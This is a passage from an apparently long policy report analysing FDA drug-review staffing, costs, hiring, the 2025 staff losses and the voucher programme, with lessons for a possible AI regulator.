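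Some people instead divide the whole programme's staff by the number of applications, which gives a much larger figure. The table shows how the result depends on which work is counted, using averages for fiscal 2020 to 2024.

| Work included | Hours per original application | FTEs per original application |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review of original applications | 4,969 | 2.4 |
| The same, with a share of leave, training, policy and other work | 13,119 | 6.3 |
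| All direct review, including trials, meetings and supplements | 20,794 | 10.0 |
| Whole programme in the two centers | 54,902 | 26.4 |

The 10.0 FTEs in the third row match the estimate of 10 paid FTEs for a novel product only by coincidence. The third-row figure includes direct work on trials, meetings and approved drugs but no leave or training, while the estimate for a novel product includes leave and training but no trials, meetings or supplements.

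The whole-programme figure of about 26 FTEs measures the size of the organisation the FDA maintains for each new application it receives, but is a poor measure of how much work the application causes. About 22 percent of direct hours go to supplements, annual reports, follow-up studies and risk programmes, nearly all for products the FDA has already approved. Excluding that work leaves 16,300 direct hours per original application, most of them spent overseeing trials.

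The ratio can also change sharply without any change in how reviewers work. Whole-programme hours per original application rose 40 percent, from 48,300 in fiscal 2020 to 67,600 in fiscal 2024. Total hours grew by only 16 percent, but the number of applications fell from 156 to 129. Much of the staff's work concerns trials and approved drugs, and that work continues when companies file fewer applications.

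Official staff totals give an even higher figure of about 39 FTEs for each original application filed in fiscal 2024. The FDA reports that fees and appropriations supported 5,001 FTEs that year. The hours recorded by the two centers account for only 4,194 of these. Most of the other 800 or so represent inspectors, the Commissioner's Office and central services, such as those the FDA pays for through its working capital fund.

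The FDA's figures for individual offices add up to about 5,150 FTEs for fiscal 2025. About half were in four drug center offices that supply most of the center's scientific reviewers.

| Office in the drug center | FTEs on the prescription drug programme, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| New Drugs | 1,313 |
| Translational Sciences | 597 |
| Pharmaceutical Quality | 443 |
| Surveillance and Epidemiology | 268 |

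These include each office's managers and support staff as well as its reviewers. The programme also pays for people who may never review an application, including about 82 FTEs in the Office of the Chief Counsel.

### The cost of an application

The FDA puts the average total cost of an FTE in the programme at $236,465 for fiscal 2025, up 4 percent on the year before. At that rate, the 7,849 direct hours for a novel product would cost about $0.9 million. Adding the product's share of leave, training and other work raises the estimate to $2.4 million.

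The agency's own accounts also support a higher figure of about $341,000 per FTE, which is the $1.76 billion it spent on the drug review process that year divided by the 5,150 FTEs. The FDA doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may leave out some contracts, computer systems or other operating costs. At the higher figure, reviewing a novel product would cost about $3.4 million.

Dividing the full $1.76 billion by the 157 original applications filed in fiscal 2025 gives $11.2 million per application. The $1.76 billion pays for the whole programme, so the FDA would save far less than $11.2 million if it received one fewer application.

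## What happens when reviewers are added or lost?

If the FDA needs about 7,849 hours of direct work to review a novel drug, hiring more reviewers should let it decide sooner, and losing them should make it slower or less thorough. The agency nearly doubled its drug review staff between 1992 and 2004, and it lost about a fifth of its reviewers in 2025. These changes are only rough tests, because Congress introduced deadlines at the same time as the fees that paid for new staff, and the 2025 departures came during a rapid turnover of the agency's leaders.

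### Growth under user fees

Before 1992, the FDA had too few reviewers to meet demand and couldn't afford computers for all of them, according to its 2005 white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. Company fees then paid for most of the growth in reviewers. The table adds recent figures to the white paper's.

| Measure | Early 1990s | Early 2000s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in the drug review programme (FTEs) | 1,277 (1992) | 2,503 (2004) | 5,001 (2024) |
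| Median approval time, priority | 13.2 months (1993) | 6.4 months (2003) | 8.0 months (2025) |
| Median approval time, standard | 22.1 months (1993) | 13.8 months (2003) | 12.0 months (2025) |

Approvals became much faster when the FDA's staff first doubled, but not when it doubled again, partly because the agency times its decisions to its goal dates. For novel drugs, it now counts those dates from the end of the 60-day filing period, rather than from the day it receives the application, as it did in 2003. The agency has also put much of its added staff time into overseeing trials and meeting companies, which doesn't shorten the measured review.

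Even in the first period, extra labour probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Between fiscal 1993 and 2004, the number of original applications filed per year rose by over 50 percent, efficacy supplements rose by over 80 percent, and manufacturing supplements doubled. The number of staff per original application therefore rose by 30 percent at most, while the median time for a priority drug fell by half. The FDA had also bought computers and told companies how to prepare better applications.

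Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard scholar who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, tried to separate the effect of staff numbers from the effect of fees. In a *Health Affairs* article, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) compared approval times for 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the FDA's staffing and each company's characteristics. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

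The researchers could make this comparison because the FDA had started hiring before companies paid any fees. Larger federal budgets let its review staff grow rapidly for about five years before PDUFA, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people," concluded Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors.

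A reduction in review time of 3.3 months per 100 added employees can't hold at every staffing level. The drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At that rate, the growth would have cut review times by almost 45 months, twice the median review time for a standard drug in 1993.

A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), suggests why the benefit shrinks. It analysed 1,034 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated that for each extra employee in the drug center, the agency was about 0.1 percent more likely to approve a not-yet-approved drug in a given month, after adjusting for the year, the month of the review and the company.

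A hundred extra employees would therefore raise the monthly chance by roughly 10 percent. The published figure is rounded, so the true value could be from 5 to 16 percent. If the chance were the same every month, a 10 percent rise would cut a median of 22 months by about two months, but a median of six months by less than three weeks. A new agency with a backlog could therefore speed up a lot with its first few hundred reviewers and much less with later ones.

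Faster approval gets both useful and harmful drugs to patients sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that PDUFA had produced a net gain of $14 billion to $31 billion for drug companies and consumers combined. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), also gave results in years of life, estimating that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years. Its upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years, the estimated loss from drugs that companies submitted in PDUFA's first ten years and that later left the market for safety reasons.

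The estimate of harm is weaker than the estimate of benefit because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and many side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004, the method gave about 1,350 deaths. Graham and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2005) used health insurance records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent of those were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, the lower figure implies that more than 600,000 years of life were lost, about twice the largest estimate of PDUFA's benefit.

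PDUFA caused that loss only if a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx or noticed the danger in time, which is hard to establish. Neither calculation separates the effect of extra reviewers from the effect of the deadlines, because the same law introduced both.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tried to isolate the effect of the deadlines by comparing drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. About 14 percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3 percent of the other drugs.

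The FDA disputed the data, and Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not replicate the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the drug center, pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who led drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

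Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. In the new figures, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, so the risk was three times as high rather than nearly five times.

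Those percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings changed the ratio a great deal. The correction didn't settle Throckmorton's objection either. Carpenter's team put only 28 percent of the drugs in the near-deadline group, which is far from a vast majority. The two sides may have counted differently, for example in how they treated drugs that needed a second round of review.

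The 2012 study used more years of data and gave stronger results. Carpenter and colleagues first checked whether deadlines had changed the timing of approvals. For priority drugs under a six-month deadline, the chance of approval in the sixth month was eight times as high as in the fourth and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before PDUFA, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. Approvals of standard drugs showed a similar peak at twelve months, which moved to ten when the FDA shortened the deadline.

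The researchers then tracked 337 novel drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

A drug with awkward evidence might both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and turn out to be less safe, in which case the deadline would not be the cause of the lower safety. To allow for this, the team adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. The association remained, but these adjustments can't capture everything that made a particular drug difficult.

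The researchers suspected that the damage occurs late in the review, when the FDA settles the label and the plan for managing risks. That is plausible, since a team short of time can finish analyzing the trials and still rush the warnings.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. They expected this to keep reviews equally efficient without the added safety risk, according to Psychiatric Times. No one has tested the idea directly, because the FDA has never had PDUFA's staff without PDUFA's deadlines.

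### The departures of 2025

The FDA lost more than 3,000 employees in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts, early retirements and resignations. Many of them did not review drugs, including the entire communications team. But the agency estimated that it had also lost one-fifth of its review staff (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*), and the Associated Press found that the drug center had lost nearly 20 percent of its staff.

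The losses continued late into the year. Between July and September, 746 people left the drug center and six joined, while the biologics center lost 194 and gained four. These figures come from Endpoints News, as summarised in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). (The FDA Group is a consultancy that sells regulatory help to drug companies.)

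Endpoints also examined all 53 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in 2025 and found little sign of delay. Only two took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, and in both cases the FDA had extended the review to study new data. The agency approved more than 20 of the drugs within eight months. The investment bank Jefferies similarly found that approvals and rejections were in line with past years.

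However, an analysis of approved drugs misses delays in applications that are still pending. RBC Capital Markets looked at supplements as well as new drugs, and its results were less reassuring, which its analysts blamed on short staffing. The table shows RBC's figures alongside a count for the first half of 2026 by the trade publication BioSpace (2026).

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
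|---|---|---|
| Approvals completed on time, new and supplemental (RBC) | 85–90% (historical range) | 78% (second half of 2025) |
| All decisions counted (BioSpace) | 85 (first half of 2025) | 79 (first half of 2026) |
| Novel approvals (BioSpace) | 19 (first half of 2025) | 26 (first half of 2026) |
| Novel applications rejected (BioSpace) | 6 (first half of 2025) | 8 (first half of 2026) |

The drop from 85 decisions to 79 is only 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance or a change in what companies submitted. BioSpace's count also covers only a small part of the FDA's output, since the agency handles thousands of submissions a year.

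Decisions on novel drugs rose from 25 to 34. If BioSpace's totals include all of these, other decisions fell by a quarter, from 60 to 45. RBC also found a fall in punctuality when it included supplements, while Endpoints found almost no delay among novel drugs alone. Both comparisons would make sense if managers had protected the most prominent reviews and let other work fall behind.

The FDA has been slow to replace the people it lost. Hiring rose in the last three months of 2025, but more people still left than joined (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA's Drugs, Biologics Centers See Increased Hiring*). In June 2026, officials said they wanted to recruit 2,200 people across the agency and had secured about 600 (BioSpace, 2026, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year's DOGE cuts*). By the end of September, the drug center had a net gain of just ten employees, and the biologics center had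 shrunk by another 36.

Bilodeau (2026) reported in November, in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and that companies were finding it more difficult to work with. Meetings and everyday correspondence are a likely place for a shortage to appear, because companies request thousands of meetings a year and a late reply attracts less attention than a late decision on a new drug.

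### Spare capacity or a delayed effect?

These figures could mean that the FDA had more staff than it needed to meet its deadlines. If the 2003 estimate of 3.3 months per 100 people also worked in reverse, the drug center's net loss of 740 people in a single quarter would have added two years to the typical review, but reviews have not slowed by anything close to that. Even if the whole programme lost a fifth of its 5,001 FTEs, it would still have about 4,000, 60 percent more than in 2004.

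The spare capacity may consist largely of useful work that can wait, though not indefinitely, rather than a fifth of the staff having nothing to do. Original applications accounted for only about 9 percent of the hours that the two centers recorded on the drug program in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Managers who lose people can postpone policy work, guidance and training, and move staff to the applications with the nearest deadlines. Karim Mikhail, who heads the biologics center, said in June that it was lending experts from one team to another until it could hire.

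The competing explanation is that the full effects have not appeared yet. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that approvals are "lagging indicators" of how well the FDA was working months earlier. He thought the first half of 2026 reflected the previous year's chaos. He also suggested that anxious staff had hurried to finish applications in early 2025, which would make that period an unusually high baseline.

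The review calendar supports part of his argument. Before the largest staff losses, companies had already submitted most of the standard applications that the FDA approved in 2025, so reviewers had done some of the work. The same reviewers had overseen many of the drugs in human trials. When they leave, the agency loses their knowledge, and for a drug in an early trial it may not notice the loss until the company applies for approval several years later.

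But a delayed slowdown should have begun to show by autumn 2026. A standard application for a novel drug that arrived in October 2025, after the departures, had a goal date in October 2026. That month Jefferies, citing what it called anecdotal evidence, wrote that the FDA appeared to be acting by its goal dates or their extensions. In late November, BioSpace (2026) reported one recent delay, for a lung drug from Savara. Analysts thought a lack of staff might be the cause. The fiscal 2026 performance report will be a better test, because it will also cover less prominent work.

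At least ten people led one of the two review centers between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Andrew Tsai, a Jefferies analyst, attributed part of the fall in decisions to this turnover, since temporary directors spend time learning the job and reorganising staff. Losing reviewers under stable management might have had a smaller effect.

Any effect on quality would take longer to see. Vioxx was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it. If tired or inexperienced reviewers missed something in 2025, the FDA may not find out until the end of the decade, and the punctuality figures would not show the mistake in the meantime.

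### Fast reviews without more reviewers

In June 2025, during these losses, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher for products that served national priorities such as public health needs or domestic manufacturing. The agency promised that a voucher would cut the review from 10–12 months to one or two. Specialists would work on the application at the same time and then meet for a day to discuss it.

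Some of the time saved came from doing work before the review officially started. Companies had to submit the manufacturing section and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so the FDA would have parts of the file for at least three or four months in all. The FDA could also extend a review if the application was incomplete or the trial results were ambiguous.

Saving the rest of the time would require more people working at once. A full-time employee is paid for about 350 hours in two months. At 7,849 direct hours, a typical novel drug would need 23 people working on nothing else for that time, compared with six over the eight months of a priority review. A one-month review would need 45. The FDA was not recruiting extra reviewers for the scheme, so a voucher review that needed this many would have taken them from other applications. An AI agency working within the 30-day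 window in Trump's executive order would also need more people at once than if it had longer to do the same work.

The FDA's priority voucher program met its promised review times at first. By March 2026, the agency had approved four voucher products, each within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). They included a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy and an antibiotic, Augmentin XR, that the FDA had first approved in 2002. Familiar products like these may need far less work than a novel drug. If a review took 740 hours, the average for an efficacy supplement, two or three people could finish it in two months.

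Novel drugs put more strain on reviewers. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* describes the review of an obesity pill from Eli Lilly, whose executives expected approval within two months. That left no time for the usual 60-day check that an application is complete. Lilly asked the FDA to do the check in one week, and they settled on two. When reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official reportedly told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." A spokesman for the health department declined to discuss the case but said reviewers can adjust timelines as needed. The FDA later approved the pill.

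The scheme also moved the decision to a committee of senior officials, who voted on each approval. In an ordinary review, career scientists and their immediate supervisors nearly always decide. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, declined to sign off on voucher approvals, as did another senior official who had concerns about their legality. In June 2026, the center's acting director confirmed in a memo that his predecessor had interfered in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug, as reported in BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*. The vouchers are therefore a poor test of speed alone, since a fast review by an independent team might have gone better.

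The FDA commissioner's voucher programme slowed after its founder, Marty Makary, resigned as commissioner in May. Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* (2026) reports that the FDA then stopped routinely requiring a meeting with the senior committee. By November, the agency had approved 12 of the 22 products with vouchers but had issued no new vouchers since Makary left. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the FDA had shelved the programme. An FDA spokesperson said work under the pilot programme was continuing.

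Nine products remain in the programme and may return to the standard timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). The reports on the programme don't give staff hours for the 12 approved products or identify which other reviews had to wait, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the speed came from better organisation and how much from delaying other companies' applications.

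## Do FDA reviewers match the expertise of the companies they regulate?

A drug company knows its own product better than the FDA does. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2003) reports that in 1998 a new drug took a little over five years on average to get from its first clinical tests to the market. A company scientist could therefore spend years on a single compound, compared with about 460 hours for each person on the illustrative Romvimza team. Large companies also have far more staff. Pfizer has 81,000 employees and Merck has about 75,000, compared with roughly 18,000 at the FDA, according to Conti's *Yes, FDA's workforce doubled since 2007. Here's how and why it did* (2025). Conti cautions that the comparison isn't direct, because most drug company employees don't do research and many FDA employees regulate food, tobacco or devices.

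The FDA knows more than any company about competing products. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics center, said in March 2025 that one of the center's offices was overseeing about 3,000 active investigational new drug files. A company sees its own confidential data and what its rivals publish. A reviewer who has seen liver damage in one company's trial can look for it in another company's similar drug, though trade secret law bars the reviewer from telling the second company where the concern came from.

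Reviewers also need to be good at judging evidence, which depends less on knowing a particular molecule. The inspector general's staff sat in on 17 FDA meetings. In one, a company proposed toxicity tests for a sample of its trial participants, and the FDA encouraged it to test all of them. In several others, reviewers pressed companies to design trials that anticipated how doctors would use the drug. In the inspector general's view, an effective review considers both what the company submitted and what it should have submitted.

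Reviewers don't have to match the company's knowledge of its product, because the company has to put much of that knowledge into the application. But they do have to notice what is missing, which takes experience and time. The FDA has often been short of one or the other.

### What reviewers and companies said in 2003

The inspector general surveyed reviewers at the FDA's drug center and the companies that had recently won approvals. The survey is old, but both groups answered questions about the same decisions.

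| Share who agreed | FDA reviewers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work | 78% | 86% |
| Confident in its decisions on safety | 64% | 82% |
| Contact before the application helps the review | 94% | 96% |
| Contact during the review helps | 89% | 98% |

Both the companies and the FDA's reviewers regarded the agency's in-house expertise as a key asset. The companies' answers are weaker evidence than they look, because every company surveyed had won at least one approval between 1999 and 2001, and only 72 replied. The reviewers' lower confidence on safety is more worrying, although about 47 percent of them responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

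Reviewers complained mainly about a lack of time. Among those with at least five years at the agency, 40 percent said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said six months was too short for a priority review, and 25 percent said ten months was too short for a standard one. Both deadlines are now two months longer for novel drugs.

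The shortage of time also affected reviewers' expertise. In the survey, 59 percent of reviewers said they had little time for professional development. Reviewers also had little time to study the trial databases that companies had sent to the FDA over the years. Those databases are the agency's main advantage over any single company, and the inspector general recommended that the FDA do more research with them.

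Some reviewers may have kept their doubts to themselves, which would have deprived the FDA of some of their expertise. Twenty-one percent said their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all, and the inspector general suggested that people might avoid raising disputes for fear of slowing a review.

The inspector general did not examine whether the FDA's decisions were scientifically correct, and found no evidence of a threat to public health. In interviews, reviewers said they did not think they were ignoring important data to meet deadlines.

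*FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), written by outside scientists on a subcommittee of the FDA's Science Board, was harsher than the inspector general had been four years earlier. It concluded that the FDA's scientific workforce lacked the capacity and capability to fulfil the agency's mission. The subcommittee judged the whole agency, including food safety, while the inspector general had looked only at the drug center, where company fees had already paid for about 700 extra employees. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither is a reliable guide to the reviewers of 2026.

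### Experience and departures

Rapid hiring can lower a staff's average expertise for several years. An older Pink Sheet article, *CDER's Generational Shift*, reported that after two years of heavy recruitment, 38 percent of employees at the FDA's drug center had worked there for less than two years. The proportion was the same in the center's Office of New Drugs, which employs many of the physicians who review applications. New reviewers may know medicine or statistics well, but they still have to learn how the FDA conducts a review, and experienced colleagues have to find time to teach them.

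The staff had become much more experienced by November 2024, when median length of service was 11 years at the drug center and 13 at the biologics center, according to Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025). The FDA published this independent assessment in August 2025, but its data end on 31 January 2025, before most of that year's departures.

The table compares annual departure rates before and during those losses. The rate in the last row is the number of departures listed in FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* divided by the number of staff at the start of the year.

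| Period | Drug center | Biologics center |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | 5.5% | – |
| Fiscal 2018–2020, average | 6% | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 20% | 24% |

The departures in the last row include people who moved to other parts of the FDA, so the agency as a whole did not lose all of their knowledge.

Averages can hide shortages in particular disciplines. In fiscal 2001, the drug center lost 8.4 percent of its medical officers and 6.9 percent of its pharmacologists. In an internal survey from about that time, half the reviewers who responded said their workload was an influential reason to consider leaving.

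The 2025 losses included both newcomers, who were laid off as probationary employees, and veterans who took early retirement, so it isn't clear whether the remaining staff were more or less experienced on average than before. The biologics center was more exposed to retirements, because 21 percent of its staff were already eligible to retire, compared with 16 percent across the FDA. It also reviews gene therapies, the first of which the FDA approved only in 2017, so experienced replacements may be especially hard to recruit.

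Before 2025, the contractor judged that the FDA kept its staff better than industry did. That is plausible, but the contractor took its figure for industry turnover, 15 to 20 percent a year, from an article on LinkedIn. The comparison with other science and finance agencies is more reliable because it rests on official personnel data. In those data, about 3 percent of the FDA's employees left over part of fiscal 2024, compared with 3.4 to 4.9 percent at NASA, the National Institutes of Health and two other agencies.

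Some reviewers leave to work for the companies they used to regulate. Bien and Prasad (*BMJ*, 2016) traced cancer and blood-disease reviewers and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for drug companies. That is a small sample from one specialty. In fiscal 2024, only about 1 percent of the drug center's staff, roughly 60 people, resigned from federal service, although retired reviewers can also take industry jobs.

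Critics worry that reviewers who hope for a job in industry will go easy on companies. The inspector general found that many reviewers had moved the other way, leaving industry or universities to work at the FDA. They bring knowledge of companies' drug development that the agency would struggle to teach. A regulator that refused to hire from industry would avoid some conflicts of interest but have far fewer experts to choose from.

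### Pay and slow hiring

The FDA can pay some specialists more than ordinary civil servants. The general federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the FDA pay scientific, technical and professional staff up to the president's salary of $400,000. This power, which the agency calls its Title 21 authority, has 18 pay bands and also lets the FDA fill jobs without the lengthy public advertising that ordinary posts require.

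Eastern Research Group, a contractor, found that the FDA cannot match industry salaries even with its Title 21 pay authority. Staff said they might leave because of pay and a lack of promotion routes. The contractor recommended moving more employees to Title 21 as the budget allowed. With higher pay, the same fees would fund fewer reviewers.

Title 21 has also sped up part of the hiring process. The table shows the average time in fiscal 2024 from when the central hiring office received a candidate's papers to when it confirmed a start date.

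| Hiring route | Vacancies | Average working days |
|---|---|---|
| Title 21, physicians | 168 | 27 |
| Title 21, other non-executive staff | 372 | 36 |
| Ordinary competitive promotion | 25 | 162 |

The three routes aren't fully comparable. For most Title 21 jobs, the review office finds and interviews candidates before the count of days begins, whereas the count for the ordinary route includes 79 days for interviews and selection. FDA staff estimated that the whole process usually took between 5 and 18 months. The contractor could not calculate an average because the agency kept the data in separate systems.

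New employees described long waits without news, which led some to believe the FDA had rejected them and to look for other jobs. The contractor heard only from people who eventually joined, so it can't say how many candidates the agency lost.

Personnel staff and scientific managers also disagreed about who was qualified. The central office sometimes rejected candidates over small differences between their experience and the job description, and sometimes passed people managers considered unqualified. Under Title 21, the central office checks qualifications only after a manager has chosen someone, so an office can spend hours processing a candidate it isn't allowed to hire. Such disputes could be more common in a new field like AI evaluation, where few people have conventional credentials.

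People also worked at the FDA for reasons other than money. In the 2024 surveys, 93 percent of new staff at the two centers were satisfied with their decision to join. Many employees cited the agency's public health mission, and most said full-time telework and flexible hours influenced their decision to stay. The government ended remote work arrangements in January 2025. The contractor predicted that departures would rise substantially that year, and they did.

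### Borrowing outside experts

The FDA doesn't need a permanent employee for every subject because it can hire outside specialists as part-time "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. Many members of its advisory committees have this status. A committee can include patients, consumers and an industry representative as well as scientists. It usually votes in public, but the FDA can disregard the vote.

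A committee helps most when a drug raises a question that the agency's own staff rarely encounter, but it takes time to organise. The drug center held 40 committee meetings on new drug applications in 1998 but only 23 in 2001. The number fell partly because companies were submitting fewer applications, but managers also told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the deadlines left little time for meetings. The office suggested giving reviewers another month or two when they wanted a committee's advice.

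Outside experts can't replace permanent staff. They usually see one product for a short time, while a reviewer may follow it through years of trials and compare it with confidential data from its competitors. The people who know most about a new type of drug may have worked for the company that makes it. The FDA needs employees who know enough to choose the right advisers and recognise when their advice is wrong.

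### How the FDA plans and pays for its staff

The inspector general put the drug center's spending on new drug applications at $187 million in fiscal 2000. Company fees covered $86 million of that, or 46 percent. As the workload grew, Congress and the FDA needed a way to raise the fees without renegotiating them every year.

The FDA's first attempts to account for review workload were fairly crude. From fiscal 2003, it adjusted its fee revenue for changes in the number of submissions, giving more weight to the types that took more work. In 2007 it added a "complexity factor", calculated by counting five kinds of review activity, but dropped it in the next five-year agreement because counting documents and meetings proved a poor measure of how difficult a product was to review.

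Since fiscal 2021, the FDA has used what it calls the capacity planning adjustment, which relies on year-round timesheets. The calculation has four steps:

1. Analysts forecast how many submissions of each type will arrive.
2. They use past staff hours to estimate how many more FTEs the work will need.
3. Managers adjust that number, including for how many people the agency can realistically hire.
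4. The FDA converts the adjusted number into money and adds it to the total it collects in fees.

For example, suppose the FDA expected ten more novel drugs than its present staff could handle. At 7,849 direct hours each, reviewing them would take 78,490 hours, or about 38 FTEs before allowing for leave and training. If managers thought they could recruit only 15 people, the companies would pay for 15, and the existing staff would have to do the rest of the work or delay it.

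The third step has made a large difference. One year the formula called for more than 300 additional FTEs, which would have cost companies another $98.7 million, or at most about $329,000 per FTE. The agency chose to fund only a small fraction of them, partly because of the cost and partly because it doubted it could hire so many, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs*.

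Eastern Research Group found that the FDA's forecasts of the staff it would need for prescription drugs had been within 10 percent of the actual figures every year since 2021. This accuracy shows only that the agency can predict how many hours its staff will record. If a thorough assessment needs 500 hours but the reviewer has time for only 400, the reviewer will record 400, and the agency will base its next forecast on that number. An AI regulator that copied the method would need an independent check on review quality, or it could build an early staff shortage into all its later budgets.

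The formula also counts only direct review and its internal support, leaving out indirect work. That omission would matter more in a new field, where a regulator would have to write most of its standards from scratch, than it does for drugs.

In fiscal 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application that included clinical data. This fee is higher than the estimated cost of reviewing a novel product, $2.4 million to $3.4 million, because fees also help pay for trial oversight and other work. Application fees are supposed to raise only a fifth of fee revenue. The rest comes from annual charges on approved products, which keep the agency's income steadier when companies file fewer applications.

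### Promised posts and actual staff

Funding for new posts doesn't guarantee that the FDA can fill them. Under the current fee agreement (fiscal 2023 to 2027), the agency promised to fill 352 new posts, and it had filled 275 by September 2025. The December figures in FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* add up to 282.

| Fiscal year of the goal | Posts promised | Filled by 31 December 2025 | Share filled |
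|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 210 | 201 | 96% |
| 2024 | 79 | 64 | 81% |
| 2025 | 44 | 17 | 39% |
| 2026 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The remaining four posts are due in fiscal 2027. The FDA had filled 151 of the first year's 210 posts by the end of fiscal 2023, including some filled before the year began, and needed more than another year to fill most of the others. Some of the people it counts as hires had moved from other jobs at the agency.

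The number of posts filled is also a poor measure of staff size because it doesn't account for departures. The drug and biologics centers had 6,718 employees when the agreement began in October 2022, 7,417 two years later, and 6,010 at the end of 2025. Although the FDA had filled about 80 percent of the promised posts, the two centers ended up with roughly 700 fewer people than they started with. These totals include all staff at the centers, including those who work on generic drugs, so they don't show how many prescription drug reviewers left.

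In the last three months of 2025, the two centers together gained 55 people and lost 145. The drug center hired more people in the following quarter, but more people still left than joined, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

Companies have reason to object if they pay for reviewers the FDA never hires. Under the medical device agreement, Conti reports, the FDA had to use the unspent money to lower companies' registration fees in fiscal 2027 if its device center missed its 2025 hiring goal by more than 10 percent. An AI agency funded by developers could adopt the same rule, which would protect the developers but wouldn't produce more evaluators.

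The FDA and the drug industry have negotiated the next agreement, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. During the talks, FDA officials attributed part of the increase in staffing to hiring in fiscal 2024 and the first quarter of fiscal 2025, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency published the proposed terms on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the terms include a one-time extension of a review deadline, at the FDA's discretion. An extension would give a team more time for a difficult application without adding staff. The FDA's authority to collect fees will expire in September 2027 unless Congress passes new legislation.

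### Pay for people who test AI models

Governments face a wider pay gap when they recruit people to test frontier models. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on measuring and guarding against dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, advertised technical posts that year at £65,000 to £145,000 (up to roughly $190,000).

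The OpenAI job is senior, so it is best compared with the top of each government pay scale. Its cash salary was nearly three times the $195,200 limit on the general US scale and about 40 percent above the most the FDA can pay under the Cures Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, doesn't have that special pay authority. If Congress gave an AI agency the same authority, the agency could close much of the gap in cash pay for senior staff.

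A government agency that assesses AI models could not offer shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than the salary. A recruit from an AI developer might also have to sell existing shares to avoid a conflict of interest. The FDA already checks candidates for senior posts for such conflicts before making a final offer.

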